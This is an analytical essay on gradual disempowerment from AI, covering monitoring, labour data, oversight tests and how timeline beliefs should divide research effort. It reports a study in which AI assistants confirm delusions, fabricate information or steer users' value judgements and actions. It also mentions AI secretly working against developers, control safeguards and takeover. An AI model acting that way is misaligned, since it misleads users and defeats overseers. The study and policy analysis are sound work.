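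Gradual disempowerment is speculative in this sense, and the 20% in the toy example is the kind of number they distrust. But refusing to estimate a probability doesn't remove the need to decide. The AI Futures Project replies that they risk treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators saw that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially and others thought a global disaster too speculative to plan for. A government then couldn't calculate the odds of a disaster precisely, but it could tell that they were high enough to justify buying masks.

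Uncertain estimates of risk justify cheap policies more easily than expensive ones. An estimate that the risk lies between 1% and 40% is enough to justify publishing layoff notices, but not rebuilding the tax system.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. The internet became safer through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without governments restricting access to computers. They argue that a ban on spreading dangerous AI relies on a single barrier and would fail after one breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train.

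Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. California's law hardly fits this description. It restricts the employer that makes the decision, and it went through two legislative sessions and a veto. Most of the hedges in the table are closer to ordinary lawmaking than to the emergency powers that worry them, although mandatory interoperability would place a heavy burden on AI companies before anyone had shown that the companies were causing this harm.

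Resilience also means something different when the threat is gradual disempowerment. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack because its staff are still there and still want to restore them. But citizens who lose their influence also lose the means of getting it back, so a government that wants resilience has to protect those means beforehand as well as prepare for recovery. For this threat, resilience and hedging call for much the same policies.

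Kapoor and Narayanan may still be right about why resilience policies are scarce. Resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and private bodies to work together, and the two think decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have left the American government bad at this. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, whereas protecting citizens' bargaining power would take tax, labour and election laws, passed by different bodies and enforced for years. Governments that expect to have little time would do well to begin with measures that agencies can already carry out.

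## Can monitoring give useful warning without a settled theory?

Agencies can start collecting data before anyone settles the theory. If statisticians begin in 2027 and researchers agree on their concepts in 2030, the researchers will have three years of records to test those concepts on. They will also have a baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell whether people are losing influence or never had much.

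Monitoring is difficult without a settled theory because the theory determines what to measure. Someone who shares Davidson's view would track who owns the AI companies and who commands a state's AI systems, while someone who shares Kulveit's would track whether institutions still respond to anybody. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-running studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects, but only as the concept becomes clearer. Waiting for that clarity would bring back the evidence dilemma.

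Monitoring also needs to cover more than present influence, because citizens could have plenty of influence today while their officials are forgetting how to govern without AI.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The most direct measurements so far concern individual users. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by two Anthropic researchers with Douglas and Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

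They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

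A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these harms. They counted actual disempowerment only when the transcript contained a sign of it, such as the user regretting a message the AI had written. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

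| Type of harm | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Actual harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

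The highest rate is about one conversation in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so. The figures for severe potential could be too high. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating, but a model could score that well while often rating moderate cases as severe. Small error rates also matter a lot when severe cases are rare. If, for example, the model wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 750 false alarms in this sample, where it marked only about 1,140 conversations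 as severe for distorted beliefs.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Detected harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period. New Claude models came out at about the time of the increase, but the share rose over months instead of jumping on release. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in AI. Or they may have sent less feedback about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, so an official who saw only the rising line wouldn't know whether to act.

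Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. They also did so when they had apparently come to believe something false, but not when they regretted what they had done. User satisfaction is therefore a bad indicator of disempowerment, and a company that relied on it might make the problem worse.

The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over a year. But its instructions for rating conversations are public, and other companies could use them to produce comparable figures.

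### From one user to a whole society

*Who's in Charge?* suggests how harm to users could contribute to gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If people with assistants work faster but their work reflects their values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want even while they keep their jobs. This is plausible, but the study measured only conversations, not the resulting work.

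The definition also limits what we can learn about society from the figures. Even a prisoner can count as empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. Likewise, citizens who knew that their votes no longer mattered might not count as situationally disempowered, so the measured rate could fall to zero in a country whose people had lost all their bargaining power.

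Who the users are probably matters more than how many are affected. The study gives a teenager's break-up message the same weight as a minister's speech, though it notes that members of the House of Commons appear to use AI to help write theirs. *I started with a workplace question* raises the question of when individual dependence adds up to institutions losing influence, and proposes tracking how often AI shapes consequential decisions. A ministry could apply the published rating method to its staff's conversations if it kept them confidential. A small rise among its staff would be more relevant to gradual disempowerment than a large rise among people asking for dating advice.

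### The planned index

In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that his co-author Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, was working with others on the Gradual Disempowerment Index. He called this a very hard problem. The index's makers have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

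Almost a year later, in July 2026, the index wasn't among the three listed on Metaculus, which covered AI adoption, readiness for AGI in 2030, and threats to American democracy. The democracy index is a useful precedent because it combines forecasts on 40 questions into one number. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* recommends a closer look at it because older indices rely too much on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. Forecasts on clearly worded questions are easier to check against events than an expert's rating of a country's democratic health. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and most of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about which ones to choose.

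A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, was set up to gather indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many such figures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be able to build far more than before. Interviewing them could help show which.

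Mathematical measures of power also have gaps, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* shows by comparing two of them. One, called POWER, is roughly the value a person could expect to achieve, averaged over many goals she might have. Someone who receives rewards whatever she does scores highly without influencing anything. By this measure, citizens might appear powerful in a country that paid them a generous basic income and otherwise ignored them. The other, "empowerment", measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, but not whether she can get what she wants.

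A more promising approach comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes starting with decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Researchers would track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to the smallest ones.

A hypothetical example shows why membership matters. Suppose a five-member board needs three votes to decide an appeal against a benefit refusal. If AI systems held two seats, any winning group would still include a person, but with a third seat they could decide a case without any person agreeing. The smallest winning group has three members either way, so the change can be detected only by checking who its members are. Checking membership would also distinguish a board that AI controls from one that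 a few people control, which an average such as H can't do.

Counting human seats works less well when the real decision happens earlier. If AI chose which appeals reached the board, five human members could keep their seats and have little left to decide. Moon and Boudreaux include this kind of agenda control in their model, but an inspector would have to find the earlier step before measuring it.

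### Testing forecasts on the past

Duvenaud proposes testing forecasting methods on history, because waiting until 2035 to check today's forecasts would take too long. Researchers would train a language model only on text written up to, say, 1930, and measure the probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. They would improve the prompts and supporting tools until the predictions got better, then use the same tools with a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict headlines from 2035. He prefers headlines to fixed statistics because a statistic such as the share of people with jobs may turn out to be the wrong thing to ask about.

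In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an early model of this kind, trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a reasonable first result but far from useful forecasting. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers treated a second world war as doubtful and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

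Some later facts had also leaked into the training text. The model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it produced details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks make a forecasting method look better than it is. Even a model without leaks would have learnt only from societies whose institutions needed people, so a method that predicted the 1940s well might still fail on the change that matters most here, when institutions stop needing people.

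Good forecasts may also resolve less disagreement than forecasters hope. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of participants from opposing camps differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and narrow this gap, but one of the best would narrow it by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. That disagreement was about AI catastrophe in general. Gradual disempowerment has a vaguer threat model, so its early indicators are unlikely to narrow disagreement much more.

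### Jobs as an early sign

One advantage of economic statistics is that agencies already collect them. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In late 2025 it broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. The broader question counts more firms even if none has changed what it does, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. With the question's wording unchanged, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Like the surveys of doctors and lawyers, these figures measure AI's spread, but not whether institutions need fewer people.

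Employment among young workers is closer to what matters. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may be doing the routine work that companies used to give to beginners. But interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would hurt young programmers even if AI had no effect. The first version of the study, in 2025, found that the gap remained among workers within the same firms and was concentrated where AI automates tasks instead of assisting with them. These findings favour the AI explanation but don't rule out the others.

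The 19% figure is more a warning about careers than about political influence. The researchers found no widespread displacement. If the gap spread to older workers and to government jobs, it would be stronger evidence that institutions were starting to need people less.

Counts of layoffs depend heavily on what employers choose to announce. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026. That was about 2.6 times as many as in the same period of 2025 and 21% of all cuts. A surge in November followed three quiet months, so anyone reassured by the quiet months would have been wrong within weeks.

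Another tracker makes AI's role look much larger. It had recorded 267 rounds of layoffs by 1 July, and employers explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). That share includes rounds where AI was only one cause, and it counts large and small rounds equally. Employers also have reasons to misreport AI's role. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting weak sales, while a company worried about bad publicity may not mention AI.

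### Who has to report?

American lawmakers want better figures on how AI affects the labor market, but most of their proposals weren't yet law in late 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six federal bills on the subject in the year to March 2026 and questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

The best-known bill is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under it, large employers and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would then publish the totals. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* announced the bill in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The bill was still a proposal in October, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh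 a bigger safety net*.

Another bill would make reporting voluntary. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, and that agencies could not treat a company worse for declining to take part. Companies with embarrassing figures could stay out, so the database might make the transition look gentler than it is.

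States have moved faster. Giella counts three that require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. In June 2026 New York's legislature also passed a broader bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in late July. It would cover listed companies and any business with more than 50 employees. They would have to report every March how many workers AI had displaced, how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it, which tasks AI performed and what human oversight existed.

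New York's questions about tasks and oversight would be especially useful for structural risk research. Experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be in what people do at work rather than mass unemployment. A civil servant who used to decide cases and now approves AI's decisions hasn't lost her job, so she wouldn't appear in a count of layoffs. But if each report covered the previous calendar year, the state might not hear about a change made in January until 14 months later.

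### A countdown without a threshold

Even a fast and accurate indicator is hard to use if nobody knows which level is dangerous. In March 2026, Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* tried to estimate how long governments would have. In his simulation, an institution's capacity to question AI falls by up to 8% a year as it delegates decisions, and by another 9% a year if that capacity goes unused. Lower capacity leads to more delegation, until capacity falls below a threshold and the institution can't realistically recover.

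That takes 15 to 20 years in the main scenario, 40 to 50 if capacity erodes slowly and 8 to 12 if it erodes quickly. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal ways for people to contest decisions, delay the outcome without preventing it.

These dates depend on the threshold, and the paper's text doesn't give a value for it. Suppose an institution delegates everything and never uses its own judgement, so its capacity falls by 17% a year. It has less than four years if it can't recover after losing half its capacity, but about 16 years if it can recover until only 5% is left.

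The erosion rates are doubtful too. Sahoo supports the 9% figure partly by claiming that complex skills decline by 10% to 20% a month without practice. Losing even 10% a month would leave only 28% after a year, whereas losing 9% a year would leave 91%. The work he cites for the monthly rate, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, also seems a poor fit for a claim about fading expertise.

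In his historical check, he also puts federal spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and describes this as about 86% of all federal spending, which is impossible. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be around 5%.

Sahoo acknowledges that his parameters are very uncertain and that he tested only one country. He still argues that the conclusion is robust because all three scenarios end in irreversible loss. But all three use the same basic equation, which has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Changing the rates was likely to change only the date of that loss. The simulation may be useful for describing a vicious circle, but it is not a sound basis for deciding how long monitoring can wait.

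*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* has more useful suggestions for what to measure. One is how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. A fall could mean that staff have lost the skill or confidence to object, or that the AI makes fewer mistakes. To distinguish the two, the paper suggests sending human overseers cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do.

### From a measurement to a response

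That test can be turned into a complete warning system. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a welfare agency uses AI to recommend decisions on claims, and caseworkers approve or reject the recommendations. Every three months, inspectors slip 200 fictional claims with faulty recommendations into the caseworkers' queues. At first, the caseworkers catch 80% of them. Everyone agrees beforehand that if the rate is below 70% twice in a row, the agency will hire and train staff and have them decide some claims without AI.

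Larger tests produce fewer false alarms. If caseworkers still catch 80% on average but the inspectors use only 20 fictional claims, chance alone will put the result below 70% about 9% of the time. With 200 claims, this would happen less than once in a thousand tests. Waiting for a second low result reduces false alarms further but delays the warning by another three months.

Staff and managers could also game the test. Caseworkers might learn to recognise the fictional claims, or reject almost every recommendation to be safe. Inspectors could vary the claims, include some sound recommendations, and count how many of these the caseworkers reject. A harder problem, raised by a commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that an institution may notice a failure and still not correct it, for instance because it fears liability. Inspectors should therefore also track what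 happens after a caseworker objects.

No theory establishes 70% as the right threshold, but the agency could set one using its own record, for instance by finding the catch rate below which it would make more wrongful refusals than it did before it used AI. That would give the agency a defensible reason to act, although it wouldn't identify the point of no return for a society.

Whether the warning comes in time depends on how fast skills decline and how long the response takes. Suppose the catch rate falls by 17% of its current level each year, and that below 40% too few skilled caseworkers remain to train new ones. The rate would take 36 months to fall from 70% to 40%. Suppose also that detecting and confirming the problem takes seven months, and hiring and training people takes another 18. If the agency first needed a new law, that would add 22 months, about as long as California's No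 Robo Bosses Act took.

| Speed of decline | Time between 70% and 40% | If the response is already law | If the agency needs a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 72 months | 47 months to spare | 25 months to spare |
| 17% a year | 36 months | 11 months to spare | 11 months late |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 7 months late | 29 months late |

According to CBS News, a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would create an automatic response of this kind for unemployment, doubling the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate reached 8.5%. The jobless rate is a familiar measure, and a false alarm would do little harm because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need help too. But this trigger would probably give late warning of gradual disempowerment, and it might give none if people kept their jobs but lost their say over decisions.

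The welfare agency's test would detect that kind of loss earlier, and it doesn't require choosing between Davidson's theory and Kulveit's. Under either theory, a caseworker who can't spot a bad decision can do little to stop it. But the agency could pass every test while ministers stopped listening to voters, so the test can't replace a measure of citizens' influence.

Having a response ready also helps more than better measurement. In this example, testing monthly instead of quarterly would save four months, while passing the law in advance would save 22. A legislature could pass the law now with a rough threshold and let researchers correct the threshold as the first results come in.

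## How should timeline beliefs divide effort between concepts, policy and monitoring?

Few people work on structural risk, and someone who spends next year drafting a law with a rough threshold can't spend it defining influence or testing caseworkers. The best division of effort depends on how soon AI will transform society, but the most likely date isn't enough to decide it, because the same work does more good in some futures than in others.

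### Probability and leverage

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill weigh timelines by multiplying the probability of each by its leverage, the difference a given effort makes if that timeline turns out to be true. Suppose a project could do three times as much good if AI takes 20 years as it could if AI takes two. Its designers should still fit it to the two-year case if they think that case is more than three times as likely.

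Taylor and MacAskill compare leverage in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each one is. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to automate it. Governments have hardly adopted AI, and the AI safety community has more money than it can spend well in time. By 2035, AI has had almost a decade to spread through the economy, today's leaders may have fallen behind, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower, and researchers have had nearly two more decades to work out a strategy.

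Forethought's note also separates two kinds of work. One kind reduces the risk that AI takes over, and its value is the reduction in risk times how good the future would be without a takeover. The other kind improves futures in which AI doesn't take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement times the chance of avoiding a takeover. Each kind is therefore worth more if the other succeeds. For example, preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictatorship follows.

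Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. People who can start right away should aim for the early part of that range. Funders should aim for the later part, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. Work on improving futures in which no takeover happens probably has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more.

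Structural risk research mostly belongs to the second kind. Taylor and MacAskill list gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups among the threats that researchers have publicly analysed in depth only in the last few years. They think another decade or two of progress might reveal much better ways to help.

### Two sets of guesses

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without an AI takeover, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

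| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities: that nearly all the world's resources don't end up with fewer than 20 people, that humanity avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, that enough of the people in power have good enough values, and that society doesn't later go wrong in other ways, such as by fixing its values too early. MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's mainly because he puts the third probability at 14% to 20%, while Taylor puts it at 55% to 65%.

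Both give 2035 the highest value. In the 2027 scenario, a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and by 2045 authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. But the Forethought note warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change her ranking.

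These figures are estimates of the value of preventing a takeover. They don't cover how much people could improve a future without one, and Taylor and MacAskill didn't estimate the value of structural risk work, so the figures can't be used to decide how to divide that work. Taylor and MacAskill's case for aiming work on improving the future at longer timelines is qualitative. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later, and they are unsure whether the opportunities to improve the future grow or shrink.

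The survival argument has a limited effect by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% on a short timeline and 90% on a long one. The same improvement is worth 1.5 times as much on the long timeline. Someone who thinks the short timeline is twice as likely should still focus on the short one, unless she also expects to achieve more with extra time.

Taylor and MacAskill may also underestimate how many people could come to work on structural risk. They argue that work against takeover makes less difference on longer timelines, partly because governments and philanthropists will have had time to notice the problem. The same is probably true of structural risk. If unemployment reached double figures in the 2030s, thousands of economists would study how it affects citizens' bargaining power, and the few people working on the question today would make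 less difference. Today's conceptual groundwork is therefore probably best aimed at a period closer to ten years away than twenty.

Work aimed at a later date may still need to start now. Forethought points out in its note that people can't postpone all long-timeline work without losing something, and conceptual groundwork is a good example because so many of its steps have to be done in order.

### A plan for 2027

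Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead started from a deadline. In 2025 he imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and carry out his plan, but accept no more than three months' delay. He published a rough plan because he thought the existing ones were far too thin for the stakes.

Hobbhahn's plan has two minimum aims. An AI company must keep others from stealing its models, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not succeed in secretly working against its developers. The plan's most urgent measures are to keep the AI's written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and set up safeguards that would work even if the AI were hostile. Hobbhahn also wants more basic research on how models work and how to supervise them, but he considers it too risky to rely on with only two or three years left.

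Nearly every step in the plan is a job for an AI company, and the American government mainly helps protect the project. One commenter observed that the plan assumes governments won't react in time, so it leaves out any work to get them involved or help them act well. The commenter thought this assumption was plausible but far from certain, since American national security policy has sometimes changed very quickly, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Another commenter saw no good way, without governments, to resolve the international tensions that powerful AI would cause.

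The plan doesn't include work on defining citizens' influence either. That is reasonable on Hobbhahn's assumptions, because no theory would be ready in time and a company that refuses a four-month delay is unlikely to wait for a new tax system. But his plan mostly ends once a company has AI researchers it can trust, and structural risk is largely about what happens after that. If everyone followed his priorities, nobody would have prepared the questions and test cases those AI researchers would need to work on structural risk.

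Structural risk researchers could write their own plan for the same deadline. It would leave out a new theory of the state and include only things that can take effect within about two years, such as public notices of layoffs due to AI, a response to failed oversight tests that is already in law, and a first set of test cases to hand to AI.

### How much extra weight do short timelines deserve?

Trevor Levin thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), he takes Greenblatt's rough guess about how those decisions are spread over time, multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage, and scales the results back to 100%. The last column of the table, which isn't Levin's, illustrates what happens if the multipliers are reversed.

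| Period | Share of important decisions (Greenblatt) | Levin's multiplier | Levin's result | Result with the multipliers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 71% |

Levin gives short timelines more leverage because few people are working on the problem now, and because it is easier to choose useful actions when today's companies, techniques and politicians are the ones that will matter. He says his multipliers may be totally wrong, and he adapted them from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. Even so, applying them turns the least important period into the most important one, so the ranking depends more on the guess about leverage than on the guess about dates.

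*Timelines to what?* argues that research aimed at long timelines has two disadvantages. Other people will have joined the field by then, and the researcher has to speculate about a world that may be quite different from today's. The second disadvantage applies more to detailed remedies than to basic concepts, because a good definition of lost influence shouldn't depend on which company leads or how its models work.

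Greenblatt wants most people to focus on short timelines. In a comment on Ord's essay in March 2026, he put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expects work aimed at short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives early. The counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the effort should go into improving futures without takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. Structural risk research is therefore one of the more likely exceptions to his advice.

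In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives option value as another reason to prepare for short timelines. People who plan for AI to arrive early can make a new plan if it arrives late, but people who plan for a late arrival can't recover the years they needed if it arrives early. He makes an exception for work that takes many years in sequence, such as building a community.

Conceptual groundwork partly falls under that exception. Suppose a researcher spends 2027 and 2028 helping legislators write a law before starting on a definition that takes six years. She finishes at the end of 2034 instead of 2032. The delay matters little if the deadline is 2045, but if it is 2033, she loses the whole benefit. Putting short timelines first therefore does more harm if AI arrives in six to eight years, when the groundwork might have been ready just in time, than if it arrives much later.

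Some of Delaney's other arguments depend on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and may want to concentrate on those. Delaney suggests that, for this person, the typical catastrophe might fall around the 20th percentile, the date by which they think there is a 20% chance that AI will have arrived. If the chance of AI arriving is constant each year and the median is ten years away, that date is only about three years away. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely might concentrate on longer timelines instead, because they give humanity its best chance of surviving. Delaney finds it hard to know how the arguments on the two sides balance out.

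### An example with three kinds of work

A toy calculation with invented payoffs shows how beliefs about timelines could change the choice. Citizens lose their bargaining power within three years on a short timeline, in four to ten years on a medium one, and after more than ten on a long one. The payoffs are the good that one more year of a researcher's work would do in each case.

Conceptual groundwork has little value on a short timeline because it comes too late. Policy hedges are valuable on short and medium timelines if officials can adopt them quickly, but they have little value on a long timeline, when governments could adopt better versions later. The value of monitoring falls in between, since early records help test the concepts but are useful as a warning only if the drift is slow enough.

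| Kind of work | Short | Medium | Long | Expected payoff at odds of 30/40/30 | Expected payoff at odds of 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual groundwork | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.65 |
| Monitoring | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| Policy hedges | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Someone who gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% should work on concepts, which have an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.25, compared with 2.4 for hedges. If the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, hedges are the better choice, with an expected value of 2.8 compared with 1.65 for concepts. If medium timelines stay twice as likely as long ones, hedges have the higher expected value once the probability of a short timeline passes about 44%.

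The result changes if AI systems can continue unfinished conceptual work, as Nesov expects. Suppose this raises the payoff of concepts on a short timeline from 0.5 to 2. At odds of 70/20/10, concepts then have an expected payoff of 2.7 and hedges 2.8. The probability of a short timeline at which hedges overtake concepts rises from 44% to about 67%. A person who is sure that timelines are short could still reasonably choose conceptual work if she is optimistic about handing it over to AI systems.

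The odds also have to be for when citizens lose their bargaining power, not for when AI research is automated. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI research is automated within three years, but thinks that in half of those cases citizens would keep their bargaining power for a few years longer. Her odds for structural risk are then 35/55/10 instead of 70/20/10. With those odds, concepts score about 2.9 and hedges 2.8, even without any help from AI. She therefore has almost no reason to prefer hedges, even if she agrees with the shortest forecasts for automation.

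Small changes in forecasts usually won't matter. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a plan that depends on every little update is probably too finicky to be worth pursuing. Her strategy, an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, is meant to make sense on almost any timeline. In the example, a researcher whose chance of a short timeline rises from 30% to 35% has no reason to change jobs. But the November revision by Lifland and his colleagues was much larger, and an update of that size could reverse the choice.

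Monitoring never has the highest expected payoff in this example, whatever the odds. It does have the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the payoff a researcher gets and the payoff she could have got had she known the timeline. Monitoring's largest regret is 2, when the timeline is long and concepts would have been the better choice, compared with 2.5 for concepts and 4 for hedges. Minimising regret ignores the odds, so a cautious researcher might choose monitoring even if she were 99% sure of a short timeline, when hedges would have about twice the payoff. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact as a mistake, and this example shows why.

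### Why a field should spread its effort

The table compares one more year of work on each option, so it doesn't follow that everybody should choose the winner. The tenth person drafting layoff notices will probably add less than the first. Suppose each additional person on the same kind of work adds 80% as much as the one before. A field of ten people that wants the highest expected payoff would then divide itself like this:

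| Beliefs | Conceptual groundwork | Monitoring | Policy hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 30/40/30 | 4 people | 3 people | 3 people |
| Odds of 70/20/10 | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people |
| Odds of 70/20/10, and AI can continue the concepts | 4 people | 2 people | 4 people |

A large change in timeline beliefs moves only two of the ten people. At odds of 70/20/10, the mixed allocation achieves about 39% more than assigning all ten people to hedges. Monitoring gets two or three people in every row, even though it is never the best choice for the first person.

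The 80% figure is invented, and conceptual work may not follow that pattern at first. Two theorists who answer each other's arguments could easily achieve more than twice as much as one working alone. A very small field might therefore do better to fund two theorists and no monitoring than to put one person on each kind of work. The three kinds of work also help each other. Monitoring, for example, can show that a definition doesn't work in practice.

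Which area the next person should work in depends on what others are already doing, and good figures on that are hard to find. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more against AI arriving early. He suspects that people already working on AI's risks hedge strongly, and may even be betting on an early arrival. Levin isn't sure that the AI safety field's current allocation is far from the one his weights imply.

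A commenter who disagreed with Ord's essay had seen almost no research reports on problems other than alignment that asked how anyone would solve them on short timelines. That criticism seems to apply to much structural risk research. Funders could respond by asking every applicant what the project would have produced if it had to stop after two years. A theorist, for instance, might promise a list of rejected definitions.

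### Why one researcher usually shouldn't

A single researcher has less reason to diversify than the field as a whole. If she spends half her week on legislation and half on theory, she has to learn two subjects and may never get good at either. Her work may be worthless if AI arrives earlier or later than she expected, but that risk is acceptable for the field because other researchers can cover the possibilities she ignores.

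Skill can also outweigh timelines. At odds of 70/20/10, the average person does about 1.7 times as much good with hedges as with concepts. A philosopher who is twice as productive as average on concepts, and average at drafting rules, does more good by staying with concepts. At odds of 30/40/30, a lawyer who is average at conceptual work needs to be only about 35% better than average at hedges to do more good by drafting rules. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* uses the same idea, which it calls aptitude-adjusted expected value, to compare a student's options of sprinting into technical research and staying in education to build foundations.

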